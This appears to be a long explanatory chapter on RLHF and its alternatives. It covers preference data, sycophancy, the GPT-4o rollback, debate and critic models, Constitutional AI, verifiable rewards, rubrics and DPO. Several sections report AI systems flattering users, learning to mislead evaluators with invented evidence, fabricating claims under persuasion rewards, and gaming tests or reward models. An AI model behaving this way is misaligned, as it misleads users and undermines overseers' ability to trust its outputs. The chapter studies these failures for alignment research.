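HH-RLHF comes from crowd workers, Chatbot Arena from visitors to a public website, and Community Alignment from annotators in five countries. The overall preference for agreement is weak, and in two of the datasets much of it concerns claims that deserved agreement. But when Chatbot Arena's users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, they clearly favoured answers that agreed with those claims. These results are evidence against the view that people simply prefer flattery. They suggest that a developer can avoid much of the problem by choosing judges and instructions carefully, though Bhattacharjee and colleagues did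 not train models on the three datasets to test this.

### How optimisation turns a slight preference into a habit

A weak preference in the data can have a large effect on the policy. Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief 20% of the time and corrects it 80% of the time. If 62% of labellers prefer the endorsement, the endorsement's reward is 0.5 points higher. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of endorsing the belief by exp(0.5/β), so the rate rises from 20% to 29% with β = 1 and to 97% with β = 0.1.

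In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved a general version of this result. Under weak optimisation, sycophancy increases if endorsements of false beliefs earn a higher average reward than corrections do. Under strong optimisation, the highest-scoring answers matter more than the averages, so a few very persuasive endorsements can increase sycophancy even if corrections earn a higher average reward. Optimisation has little effect when the original model nearly always corrects the user, because there are few endorsements to amplify.

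They tested the idea on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. They generated 64 answers per question that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Endorsements earned the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Best-of-n made the model more sycophantic on those questions as n grew, and less sycophantic on the others.

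This may explain why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results from optimising against Claude 2's reward model. Best-of-n made a model less likely to adopt users' wrong answers or repeat their errors. But both biased feedback on users' writing and repetition of their errors increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed too.

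Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. They prove that the right penalty keeps sycophancy at its original level while changing the trained policy as little as possible, but they didn't train a model with it. To apply the penalty, a developer needs a detector that can recognise a false belief and tell endorsement from neutrality, and the policy can learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

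They also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when people judge answers to their own prompts, because these judges may hold the misconception themselves. Chatbot Arena's high figure for invalid moral claims is consistent with this conjecture, but the three datasets differ in too many other ways for the comparison to settle it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI gave two accounts of a failure of this kind that reached the public. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

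The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, and had changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a flattering answer −1 and user ratings give it +2. With weights of 80% and 20%, the total is −0.4, so training discourages flattery. Changing only the weights, to 60% and 40%, raises the total to +0.2, so training encourages it. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

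OpenAI's automated tests looked good before the release, but none of the tests that could stop a launch measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user data. The user trial was poorly suited to finding the problem because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the new reward had trained the model to win.

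By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The company also said it would add sycophancy tests and allow behaviour problems to block a release, even when user trials went well.

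### Persuasion without correctness

A judge can also approve a false answer because its flaws are hard to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes this more common. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on two tasks.

In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, who could read the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The model's reward came from either a reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments or a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. In the second task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to check each one. Evaluators in a pilot study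 had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem.

Training raised evaluators' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers and programs were hardly more likely to be correct. The table shows how often evaluators approved incorrect ones.

| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
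| Reading questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained reading model supported its wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The coding model's incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models' outputs misled people far less.

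Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later raised a serious objection to the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They examined the experiment's code and found that the reward models for the reading task were never given the passage, and so could score an argument only on whether it sounded right. The model being trained received a passage cut to a few hundred tokens, which left out the information needed to answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model chose the same option, A or B, for about 98% of its answers.

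They then supplied the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training with the general reward model. When the new model saw only the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full text. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the programming experiment, where about a third of the problem descriptions had also been cut short.

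Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique. They said that cutting long inputs is common in training, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people without time to check a long document. The measurements of human error still stand for the models they tested, but no longer support the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models by default. The measurements do suggest what happens when the reward cannot separate true arguments from plausible ones. Judges of very difficult work may also be unable to tell them apart, even with the full input.

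Rewarding persuasion alone has a similar effect. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded small Qwen3 models only for changing a listener's beliefs. With training, the 4-billion-parameter model shifted a stubborn listener's beliefs by an average of 0.86, up from 0.49. After 100 training steps, fabricated claims had increased from about one per game to more than six. Ordinary RLHF doesn't reward persuasion so directly, but it comes close when the judge can't check the facts.

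### When the judges want different things

Labellers sometimes disagree without anyone being wrong. Suppose 60% of people like short answers, 40% like detailed ones, and each person chooses their favourite kind 90% of the time. Short answers then win 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of comparisons, so a reward model trained on everyone's choices would score them 0.32 points higher. Trained on only one group's choices, it would score that group's favourite 2.2 points higher. The combined model therefore predicts a slight preference for short answers, which neither group has.

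Training can then turn this average into a policy that gives nearly everyone the same kind of answer. If the original model gives short and detailed answers equally often, the optimal policy with β = 0.1 gives short ones 96% of the time. The two-fifths of users who want detailed answers almost never get them, and collecting more comparisons won't change that.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, given such disagreements, standard reward models rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each answer by its average share of wins against the alternatives. Training raises an answer's score if it wins more often than the reward model predicts and lowers the score if it wins less often. The scores stop moving when each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, so the answer with the highest average win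 rate gets the highest score. This result assumes that all pairs appear equally often and that the reward model can give every answer any score.

Borda count can reject the answer that most people want. If 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, then B wins, even though most people rank A first.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
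|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats each of the other answers with 60% of the vote, but B has the higher average and gets the highest score. The fitted reward model predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do. B may be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But A would have won if C had never appeared in the comparisons, so the outcome depends on which other answers the developer included.

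Siththaranjan and colleagues propose having the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer rather than a single score. A wide range may mean that people are judging by different standards. The developer can then choose answers by the lower end of the range, which favours answers that few people would rate very badly. The researchers tested this on Anthropic's data, where some labellers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Using the lower end made the reward model less likely to favour harmful answers to prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

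Other proposals model the groups separately. Shi and colleagues mention max-min methods, which try to make the worst-off group as satisfied as possible, and methods that personalise the reward. In the example of short and detailed answers, a max-min policy would give each kind of answer half the time. A personalised policy would learn what each user prefers and could satisfy nearly everyone.

Personalisation works well for a preference about length but badly for a mistaken belief. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before a question and measured how often 14 models agreed when they shouldn't have. The rate rose in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The profiles and questions were artificial, so the increase in ordinary use could be quite different. Still, a system that adapts to its users needs a way to decide which differences to accommodate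 and which to correct. The comparisons don't contain that information, because a labeller who prefers brevity and one who has the facts wrong both just choose an answer.

### Which problems could better practice fix?

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) called a problem tractable if better practice within RLHF could deal with it, and fundamental if a full solution would need something beyond RLHF. They classed careless mistakes, unrepresentative labellers and judges who lack relevant information as tractable. They classed several other problems as fundamental: people cannot evaluate difficult work and can be misled, a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society, and models can exploit imperfect rewards.

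Later evidence supports much of this division. Community Alignment contains almost no preference for agreement, which suggests that the choice of labellers and instructions matters a great deal. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested models without a user profile, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48% depending on the model, so at least some developers have almost eliminated the behaviour on questions of that kind. Sycophancy about claims that are easy to check now looks tractable.

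Other cases are harder to classify as fundamental or tractable. Wen and colleagues' reading experiment seemed to show that people can be misled, a fundamental problem, but Chandna and colleagues traced much of the failure to missing information, which is a tractable one. The limit on a single reward function is firmer, as the two-group example shows, but it applies only if the reward model has no information about the person asking. Developers can give it that information and still be using RLHF. But whatever training method they use, they have to decide whose preferences should count when one answer has to serve everybody.

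### Helping the judges

The main proposal for judging difficult work is to give people help. A second model can point out flaws, write tests for a program or break a long task into pieces that a person can check. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a person or weaker model decides between them. Proponents hope that exposing a false claim is easier than defending it, so that a judge who couldn't find the error alone can recognise it once the opposing model points it out.

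Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used the same collection of reading questions as Wen and colleagues. Judges couldn't read the passage but could see quotations that the system had checked against it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. Language-model judges' accuracy rose from 48% to 76%. Making the debaters more persuasive also improved the judges' accuracy. This contrasts with Wen and colleagues' result, where a single model became more persuasive without an opponent.

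Debate helps less when the judge already has all the information. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, found that judges answered reading questions more accurately with debate than on their own when only the debaters could see the text. The results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics and logic, where the judge had the same information as the debaters.

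Written criticism has also worked for code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI used RLHF to train a model to criticise programs. On naturally occurring bugs, people preferred its critiques to those of human reviewers in 63% of cases. The model also reported some bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it made fewer false reports than it did alone.

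These experiments mostly measure whether help improves a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers. Helping judges is harder in RLHF, because the policy keeps changing in response to the judgements and may find errors that both the person and the assistant miss. This risk is greatest when the assistant is closely related to the policy and shares its blind spots. Wen and colleagues noted that researchers had tested few forms of assistance on errors that training had made misleading. They tried a detector that looked for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It had recognised deliberately planted flaws in another model's programs almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on programs from the model they had trained.

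## Can the human judgements be replaced while reinforcement learning stays?

A developer can also keep the reinforcement learning but stop using human judgements of answers as the source of the reward. Instead, a model can compare the answers using written principles, a program can check them, or a model can grade them against a list of criteria. People still decide what counts as a good answer, but they do so in advance by writing the principles, test cases or criteria.

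### Feedback from another model

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic replaced human judgements of harm with a model's. One reason was that crowd workers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, so Anthropic's earlier assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions. The researchers also argued that nobody can read tens of thousands of labels and work out what a model will learn from them, so they wrote a list of 16 principles about harm that anyone could read, and called it a constitution.

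The researchers started with a model that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless, and gave it prompts designed to bring out harmful behaviour. When asked for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers then gave it a written instruction to identify what was harmful in its answer, and another to rewrite the answer. In the new version, the model called hacking an invasion of privacy and advised against it. The model criticised and revised its answer four times for each of 182,831 prompts, using a principle drawn at random each time. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model to give the revised answers directly, along with ordinary helpful answers to harmless prompts.

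Reinforcement learning came next. The newly trained model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a judge model read the conversation, one randomly chosen principle and both answers, marked A and B. One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers used the probabilities that the judge gave to "A" and "B" as the preference label, then trained a reward model and a policy as in RLHF.

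A probability is a better label than a bare choice. If the judge gives A 60%, the reward model's loss is lowest when A's score is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points higher than B's. If the label is simply A, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and Bai and colleagues got much worse results with such labels. Large judge models were more accurate when they reasoned in writing first, but they then settled on one answer and gave probabilities close to 0 or 1. Policies trained on those labels gave more extreme answers. The researchers therefore restricted these probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which kept the target gap for any comparison to at most 0.41 points.

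In about 18,000 comparisons between 24 versions of the models, crowd workers found the models trained with AI feedback more harmless than those trained on human labels for harm. The AI-feedback models were also almost never evasive. But this doesn't show that the judge model recognised harm better than people did. When the human labels were collected, workers had simply picked the less harmful answer, which favours refusals. For the final test, the researchers told workers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one. Human labels collected under the new instructions might have worked just as well. The advantage of AI feedback is that the developer can change the principles and relabel everything without hiring anyone.

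Overoptimisation didn't go away either. When training went on too long, the models became too harsh, or told most people who sent hostile prompts that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

The experiment still relied on a great deal of human input. People wrote the principles, the worked examples for the judge and 42,496 of the harmful prompts. They also supplied 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness, which made up 43% of the reward model's training data. The judge learned what a wise and friendly person is like from text people had written, and the judge used for written reasoning had itself been trained with RLHF. A judge trained on human preferences may have learned to favour agreement or longer answers. If so, it will pass that preference on without any labeller expressing it again.

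Later work used fewer human labels. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2023 method by Lee and colleagues, who had an off-the-shelf language model label the pairs directly and reported results comparable to those from human labels for summaries and dialogue. According to the survey, the developer saves on labelling but depends on the choice of principles and on whatever the labelling model learned in its own training.

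Written principles can also conflict. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) suggests thinking of the principles as voters, because one answer may be more helpful but also more harmful than another. Suppose 10 of 16 principles favour answer A and 6 favour B. If the developer draws a principle at random for each label, A wins 62.5% of the time, and the reward model scores it 0.51 points higher. The result would be the same with 16 people who disagreed in the same proportions, so this method has the same problems as averaging people's preferences. The developer can at least see which principles conflict and give some of them priority.

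People may also approve principles they don't actually hold. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) cites political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered. Their answers may also depend on wording, so that "AI should be honest" gets a different level of support from "AI should not deceive users". This is a reason to test a constitution with several wordings and concrete cases before training on it.

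### Checking answers with a program

For some tasks, a program can check each answer, so the developer needs no judge. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named training on such checks "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". They kept the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, but replaced the reward model with a function that returns 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

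The training used 29,946 prompts. About half were mathematics problems, for which a program extracted the model's final answer and compared it with the known one. The rest were instructions with a condition that a program could test. Training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 84.3% to 87.6%. The 70-billion-parameter model's score stayed at 93.5%.

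A correct check doesn't prevent every kind of overoptimisation. Some of the smaller model's runs reached 89.4% on GSM8K but did worse on other tests, so Lambert and colleagues chose an earlier, more balanced version. The average score across all tests tended to fall as the policy moved further from the reference model. The check measured arithmetic accurately but didn't reward the model's other skills. Preference data still helped, since PPO's value network worked best when it started as a copy of a reward model trained on preferences. But adding that reward model's scores to the check made the results noisier.

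The most striking demonstration is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek's researchers started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only learned to predict text, and skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human-written reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They rewarded the model for a correct final answer or a program that passed a set of tests, and separately for putting its reasoning and answer between the required markers. They trained it using GRPO, with 16 attempts at each question. Over 10,400 steps, the model generated about 5.3 million answers, roughly 20 times as many as InstructGPT did during reinforcement learning.

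This model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Taking the most common of 16 answers raised its accuracy to 86.7%. It also learned to write much longer reasoning, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches. DeepSeek hadn't tuned the model on demonstrations of such reasoning, but its pretraining text contained a lot of worked reasoning, including web pages with answers from OpenAI's models.

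DeepSeek chose not to use a learned reward model for reasoning tasks because it had found that policies exploited such models in large-scale training. Since it could check answers reliably, it could also let the policy move much further from the starting model. It set the KL penalty coefficient to 0.001, compared with 0.04 in its earlier mathematics work, and replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps.

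### Passing the check without doing the task

Many tasks have no such check. DeepSeek gives writing as an example. A program can count the words in a letter of condolence but can't tell whether the letter is kind. It may take years to find out whether career advice was good. Even where a check exists, it can be too slow. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each evaluation took so long, and R1 was only modestly better than V3 on those tasks.

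Flawed answers can also pass a check. A model may reach the right number through faulty reasoning, or write a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected results. Since every passing answer earns the same reward, the best policy under a KL penalty raises the probability of each by the same factor, flawed or not.

Suppose a model solves an easy programming problem properly 30% of the time and games the tests 1% of the time. Once it passes almost every time, about 3% of its programs will game the tests. If it solves a hard problem properly only 0.1% of the time and games the tests 1% of the time, that share will be 91%. Cheating is therefore most likely to become the main way of passing on problems at the edge of the model's ability, where a developer most wants the training to work. A trick that works on many problems can spread even further, and so can reward-seeking.

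With more and better tests, fewer fake solutions pass. Developers can also keep some tests out of training and use them to look for cheating, or remove problems that the model almost never solves without cheating. None of this helps when nobody knows how to write a test for the property that matters.

Checks can also encourage guessing. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that models trained this way can decline to answer less often, have confidence that matches their accuracy less well, and follow instructions less faithfully. The scoring can explain the first effect. If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. If a wrong answer instead loses c points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being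 right is above c/(1 + c). That threshold is 50% when c = 1 and 75% when c = 3. The developer still has to choose c, which means deciding how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

### Marking answers against a list

A rubric breaks the judgement of whether an answer is good into smaller questions that a judge model can answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues had a language model write a rubric for each prompt, guided by a reference answer. Each rubric item has a title, a description, a weight and one of four categories. Essential items cover critical facts or safety checks, important items cover reasoning and completeness, optional items cover style, and pitfall items cover common mistakes and omissions.

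Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen while on the blood thinner warfarin. A rubric might give 5 points for warning that the combination raises the risk of bleeding, 3 for explaining how each drug affects clotting, 3 for suggesting that the person ask a pharmacist about alternatives, and 1 for being brief. If the judge adds up the points and divides by 12, a long answer with only the warning and the explanation scores 0.67.

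Adding up points is risky, though, because a plain sum doesn't enforce the rule in Gunjal and colleagues' scheme that leaving out an essential item should invalidate the answer. An answer with no warning that meets the other three criteria scores 7/12, or 0.58, while a brief answer that contains only the warning scores 6/12, or 0.50. The developer can give zero to any answer that misses an essential item, or give that item more weight than all the others combined. But a strict rule like this makes a single mistake by the judge much more damaging.

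When every attempt at a problem fails, a single pass-or-fail reward gives GRPO nothing to learn from, but a rubric can still score an answer that meets four criteria above one that meets two. Rubrics can also strengthen automatic checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that researchers have used them to penalise spurious steps in mathematical reasoning that a check of the final answer would miss. It also describes a study in which combining automatic checks for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone.

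The judge model is still learned, so a policy can exploit it. If the rubric rewards mentioning a risk, a policy may learn to mention as many risks as possible, and a quality that isn't in the rubric gets no reward. If a model writes the rubric items from a reference answer, they can only be as good as that answer and how accurately the model interprets it. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) brings subject-matter experts back in to guide the rubrics. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) relies instead on the idea that a model can often check an answer more reliably than it can write one. That idea is convincing for checking a list of facts, but less so for judging whether a story is moving.

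### What preferences still did in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's experience with R1-Zero shows why a developer might not rely on checks alone. The model was good at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese and English. It also did poorly at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, DeepSeek-R1, in several stages.

Training began with a few thousand examples of reasoning in a natural, conversational style. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning with automatic checks and a reward for the share of words in the intended language. That reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable reasoning. The model then went through supervised training on a mixture of reasoning and other tasks, followed by a second round of reinforcement learning that combined automatic checks with learned reward models for helpfulness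 and safety.

DeepSeek-V3, not people, made the comparisons for the helpfulness model. It judged each pair of answers four times, in random order because judges can favour an answer because of its position. DeepSeek averaged the judgements, kept only pairs with a clear difference, and balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers across the dataset. This left 66,000 pairs. For safety, DeepSeek used 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines.

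The table shows scores at four points. AIME is the mathematics examination, and IF-Eval tests whether a model follows precise instructions. In ArenaHard and AlpacaEval 2.0, a judge model compares the answers with those of another system.

| | R1-Zero | After the conversational examples | Before the final reinforcement learning | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
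| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| ArenaHard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The final round barely changed the mathematics score but greatly raised scores on the two tests of general preference. Some of that improvement may reflect the preferences of judge models more than those of users. V3 had made its comparisons using ArenaHard's prompt format, so training and testing rewarded similar things.

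DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the round's 1,700 steps, because longer training against them led to reward hacking. For tasks without a reliable reward, it relied on supervised data from human annotators and ran reinforcement learning only briefly. Most of the reinforcement learning in the published recipe therefore uses automatic checks, with AI preferences added briefly at the end, while people mainly supply examples and guidelines. The recipe describes one company's practice in January 2025 and doesn't show how much human preference data goes into the leading models of late 2026.

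### Rewards from the environment

David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, want to go much further. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that human judgement limits what a system can achieve. In RLHF, an expert approves or rejects an action before seeing its consequences, which Silver and Sutton call prejudgement. If a new strategy is better than the expert realises, the system gets no reward for finding it.

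"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes that rewards come from what happens after the system acts. A cake recipe, for example, would be judged by someone who has eaten the cake rather than by an expert who has only read the recipe. Other rewards could be exam results for a language tutor, the measured strength of a new material, or sleep and resting heart rate for a health assistant. The paper's main evidence is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof started from about 100,000 formal proofs produced by people and then generated 100 million more by trial and error, with a proof-checking program confirming each step.

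The ceiling is higher than one might conclude from this argument, because RLHF is limited by what its judges can recognise as good, and people can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have written. The summarising models of 2020 overtook the human writers they had imitated, even though their reward came entirely from human comparisons. Silver and Sutton's case is therefore strongest for discoveries whose value nobody can see in advance, such as a drug that works for reasons no one yet understands.

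People would still have a role in Silver and Sutton's scheme. A network would combine signals from the environment into a reward suited to the user's goal, and feedback on the user's satisfaction would be used to adjust the network over time. For someone who wants to get fitter, the reward might at first depend on heart rate, sleep and daily steps. If the person reports being exhausted, the network would give less weight to steps. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation at two levels, in which a small amount of human feedback guides a large amount of independent learning.

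But signals from the environment can be exploited too. Some drugs lower a person's resting heart rate without making them fitter, and a tutor can raise exam results by drilling past papers. Silver and Sutton's list of possible signals includes profit and "likes", and similar user ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic in 2025. Silver and Sutton reply that people can correct a bad reward when they notice its effects, though they accept that this doesn't guarantee alignment and that autonomous systems give people fewer chances to intervene. The correction also depends on honest reports of satisfaction, which a capable system could learn to influence.

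*The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a critical reply on the Alignment Forum, is mainly about future systems in which reinforcement learning plays a far more central part than it does now. Its author expects developers to be able to train flagrant lying and cheating out of current models like OpenAI's o3, because feedback on such behaviour is as easy to give as feedback on a mathematical answer. That expectation covers only flagrant cases, since developers can penalise only the cheating they detect.

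Real-world consequences are also slow to appear and hard to trace to the decisions that caused them. A tutor might make thousands of decisions before a single exam result arrives, which makes the shortage of information in reinforcement learning much worse. Silver and Sutton hope that better estimates of future reward and learned models of the world will let a system learn before the final result arrives. AlphaProof didn't have this problem because a computer can check a proof step immediately and as often as needed.

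Sutton took the argument further in a 2026 interview with Khurram Javed, a co-founder of their company Oak Lab, published as Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Sutton said that language models succeeded by absorbing so much human text, but that reliance on human knowledge "eventually holds us back". He called synthetic training data "a big mistake", and Javed explained that people still have to decide which synthetic data is good. They didn't mention RLHF by name, but Javed's point also applies to AI feedback, where people choose the principles.

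Javed and Sutton object that a model's weights stop changing once people start using it. Neither wants to discard human knowledge. Javed had no objection to pretraining or to tuning a model afterwards, and Sutton saw no conflict in principle between prior knowledge and learning. Sutton also wants systems to learn a model of the world and plan with it, as LeCun does, though LeCun would use as little reinforcement learning as possible.

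Continual learning would make human oversight harder in one respect. A developer can test a fixed model before release and restore the previous version if something goes wrong, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. If every copy keeps learning from its own user, those tests cover only the model as it was released, and each copy may go wrong in a different way.

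## Can the reinforcement learning be dropped while human feedback stays?

LeCun thinks the reinforcement learning in RLHF gets too much credit. In a March 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), Fridman asked him why RLHF had changed language models so much. LeCun answered, "What's had the transformational effect is human feedback", and added that some ways of using that feedback are purely supervised. He also said that a reward model, which developers use for fine-tuning, would be "much more efficient" if used to plan an answer.

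If the feedback matters and the reinforcement learning doesn't, supervised training on equally good human data should work about as well as RLHF. If planning is more efficient, a model that searches for a high-scoring answer to each question should need less compute than one trained to produce such answers. Researchers have tested versions of both ideas.

### How far good examples go

The InstructGPT experiments offer a rough test of supervised training. Ouyang and colleagues report that, at 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred the model trained with reinforcement learning to the supervised-only version 73.4% of the time. But the preferred model had also learned from labellers' rankings, so the improvement could have come from the extra judgements, the reinforcement learning or both.

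The choice of examples mattered too. Ouyang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 on two public collections, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Both versions did slightly worse than the one tuned on labellers' answers to 13,000 prompts. The public collections were mostly tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification, while most of OpenAI's customers wanted help with writing or brainstorming.

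Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, took this further by tuning a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on just 1,000 examples, with no preference comparisons or reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short stories, and wrote 200 of the rest themselves in the consistent tone of a helpful assistant.

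Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models from April 2023. They rated LIMA's equal or better 65% of the time against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4. LIMA also did better than the same Llama model tuned on the 52,000 examples in the Alpaca dataset. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis.

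The percentages slightly overstate LIMA's performance because they count ties in its favour. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, since LIMA and its rivals started from different pretrained models. LIMA was weaker at handling harmful requests, where a product most needs to be reliable. Its training set had only 13 examples of how to handle a harmful or toxic request, and the model responded safely to just six of ten malicious prompts. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that LIMA was less robust than commercial models.

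LIMA did use human preferences to choose its examples, though. Zhou and colleagues took only the top answer to each Stack Exchange question, and only if it had a score of at least 10 from users' votes. They also removed answers that were too short, too long or written in the first person. They then tuned one smaller model on 2,000 filtered answers and another on 2,000 unfiltered ones, and ChatGPT rated the first half a point higher for helpfulness on a six-point scale. This supports LeCun's view that human feedback can do a lot without reinforcement learning.

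But filtering discards the bad answers, so the model can't learn from them what to avoid. Imitating a correct answer about South Africa's president makes that answer more probable, but doesn't specifically discourage a fluent wrong one. A method that trains on comparisons can use both the good answers and the bad ones.

### Training directly on the comparisons

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty:

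π⋆(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

This gives the best policy for a known reward. They turn it around to find the reward for which a given policy would be best. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β × log(π⋆(y)/π₀(y)) + β × log Z

The difficulty is Z, which nobody can calculate for real text. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Z is the same for both, so it cancels:

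r(A) − r(B) = β × log(π⋆(A)/π₀(A)) − β × log(π⋆(B)/π₀(B))

The earlier example with three answers confirms this. With β = 1, the best policy raised the probability of C from 0.20 to 0.53 and lowered that of A from 0.50 to 0.18. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are 0.98 for C and −1.02 for A. Their difference is 2, which equals the gap between the rewards of C and A.

A language model can easily calculate the probabilities it gives to two particular answers. DPO therefore puts the policy being trained, π, in place of π⋆ and uses the ordinary reward-model loss:

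loss = −log σ(β × log(π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)) − β × log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)))

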